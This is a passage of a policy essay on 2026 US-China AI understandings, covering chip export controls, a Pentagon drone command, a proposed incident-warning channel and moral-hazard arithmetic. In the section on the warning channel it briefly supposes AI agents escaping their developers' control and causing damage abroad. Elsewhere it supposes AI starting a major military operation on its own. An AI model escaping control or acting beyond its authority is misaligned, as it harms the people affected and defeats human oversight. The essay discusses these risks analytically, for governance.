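The United States did not loosen those controls after the September summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. An earlier relaxation can't have resulted from the 2026 understandings on AI either. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford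 University forum on the May summit, already described the United States as having eased controls on chips such as the H200.

The new restrictions are good evidence against the claim that the United States traded away its chip controls for a vague promise on AI, but much weaker evidence about whether the understandings made officials more or less watchful. They came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so they can't have been a reaction to it. They also followed spying allegations around Nvidia, which gave the administration a separate reason to act. Perhaps they would have been even tighter if Trump had not been about to visit China.

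The Pentagon's plans are similarly ambiguous evidence of whether the understandings have lulled the United States. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) describes a memo of 30 November on a new command that would unite the armed forces' drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027. A lulled country would be unlikely to plan such a command. But the memo came eleven days after Shenzhen, and a headquarters on that scale takes longer than that to plan, so Shenzhen probably neither prompted the command nor failed to stop it. There is also no sign that military leaders obtained the command in return for supporting the understandings, as the Joint Chiefs obtained their safeguards in 1963, and this time the administration needed no Senate vote.

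Chips and drones are rough measures of vigilance, as defence spending was in the Cold War. It would be a clearer sign of reduced vigilance if the Commerce Department stopped testing Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, which it tested in 2025, or if intelligence agencies moved their AI analysts to other work. A halt in testing would be fairly easy to notice, but the agencies would probably keep the reassignments secret.

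### Who pays when a model escapes

Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows which incidents would be serious enough. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified, since the agents and their main target were both American.

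The channel is not insurance in the ordinary sense, because neither government has promised to pay for the other's losses. It could still create some moral hazard if a government expected a warning to reduce retaliation. Suppose a country's AI agents have a 20 per cent chance of escaping and doing damage worth 100 abroad, and the victim would then retaliate, causing the responsible country a loss of 30. A precaution that costs 2 would halve the chance of escape. This cuts the country's expected loss from retaliation by 3, so the government requires the precaution. If the government expects a prompt warning to reduce the loss from retaliation to 10, the precaution cuts the expected loss by only 1, and the government drops it.

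| Situation | Does the government require the precaution? | Damage abroad if agents escape | Average damage abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | Yes | 100 | 10 |
| Warning prevents 60 per cent of the damage | No | 40 | 8 |
| Warning prevents 40 per cent of the damage | No | 60 | 12 |
| Government relies on the channel, but nobody answers | No | 100 | 20 |

In the second row, the victim is better off despite the moral hazard, because the warning prevents more damage than the lost precaution adds. In this example, a warning has to prevent at least half the damage to make up for the lost precaution. The last row combines moral hazard with false assurance. This is a realistic worry because Chinese officials have often left American calls unanswered.

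The main assumption, that a warning earns forgiveness, is doubtful. A government that reports an escape admits that its companies lost control, and may reveal what their models can do. The victim might retaliate more, because it now knows whom to blame. If so, the problem is that officials will stay silent when the channel matters most, rather than that they will become careless. It would be evidence of moral hazard if a government weakened its rules on testing or containment and cited the channel as a reason. No such case has come to light, but the channel has no known staff or procedures, so it has had little chance to change anyone's behaviour.

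### Below the line

In Bessent's narrower wordings, the understanding bars AI from starting a major operation alone but leaves drones, cyber operations and software that advises commanders largely unrestricted. If the stability–instability paradox applies here, ruling out the worst outcome might encourage more use of all three.

If the agreement covers only a small part of the danger, a slight increase in risk-taking elsewhere would be enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that AI starts a major operation on its own, and a 1 per cent chance that a smaller clash involving drones or cyberattacks grows into a war. An agreement that halves the first risk lowers the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. If it also makes smaller clashes 5 per cent more common, the second risk rises by the same amount. If each risk were 0.5 per cent to begin with, smaller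 clashes would have to become 50 per cent more common to cancel the reduction.

The best argument that the understanding encourages lower-level use is that a line at "major" operations makes everything below it look acceptable. An official who wants to deploy an autonomous weapon can tell doubtful colleagues that the two presidents considered the matter and objected only to something much bigger. Arms control offers precedents. After the naval powers limited battleships in 1922, they shifted their efforts to cruisers, and after SALT I the Pentagon asked for a long-range cruise missile that the agreement did not cover. But the naval treaty stopped countries from building battleships, which freed shipyards and money for cruisers. The Shenzhen understanding has not stopped any known programme, so it has freed no resources for other weapons.

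Others might say that the understanding merely tolerates lower-level use. Neither government would have accepted a limit on drones in 2026, and leaving drones out gives no new permission because nothing prohibited them before. The omission could still make complaints more awkward. If an uncrewed Chinese boat harassed an American destroyer, Beijing could reply that this was not a major operation and that Washington had asked for an understanding only on major operations. The United States would then probably protest less often about such encounters, or China would cite the understanding in its replies. The India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear installations is a more hopeful comparison, since India still thought it worth denying a strike on a suspected nuclear site in 2025.

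The argument that the understandings had no effect at all is that both armed forces were working on systems below the agreed limit long before it was set. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. American policy on autonomous weapons, as revised earlier that year, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. In 2018 China told United Nations talks that a fully autonomous weapon is, among other things, one that nobody can stop once it has started, so a drone with an off switch would not count. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare".

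This last argument fits the known facts best, though two weeks is far too short to test it. It is least convincing for software that advises commanders, which meets the promise automatically because an officer always makes the final decision, however little time he has to question the advice. An army seeking faster planning could hand nearly all the work to AI and still claim to have a human involved. The understanding might make that look responsible, although commanders have many other reasons to want faster advice. Evidence of encouragement would include military manuals that cite the understanding, or an increase in uncrewed encounters well above the earlier trend.

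### Groundwork or gesture

Supporters of the understandings mostly value what might come next. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September steps as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" instead of relying on two leaders who get on well (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Fudan University (2026) similarly argued in May that the Beijing summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. A contributor to DigiChina counted the start of institution-building among that summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has stressed using the dialogue well to prevent misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability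 in China-US ties* (2026).

Sceptics think the understandings contain very little substance so far. Fortune called the Chinese statement "light on details" and saw no major breakthroughs in September. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

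Kreps's point also weakens the charge that the understandings crowd out something stronger, since there is no sign that either government was close to accepting a strict treaty. The understandings do give Trump and Xi something to show people worried about AI, much as companies use their pledges. Crowding out would be more believable if officials began rejecting inspection proposals on the grounds that the presidents had already dealt with the matter.

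The sceptics' account also does not fit easily with a warning about false assurance, since few people will rely on understandings that everyone can see are thin. The danger would grow if officials persuaded the public, or each other, that a working safeguard existed before anyone had built it. Bessent came close to doing this in November when he presented a military commitment as settled, although the Chinese account did not mention it.

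The supporters' case depends on follow-up, which has been slow or at least hard to see. On 11 November Bessent said the two countries had launched the AI dialogue (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce will probably take up much of their time. A signed military memorandum, an agreed wording for the Shenzhen promise or a successful test message on the incident channel would each be more useful than another general statement about human control.
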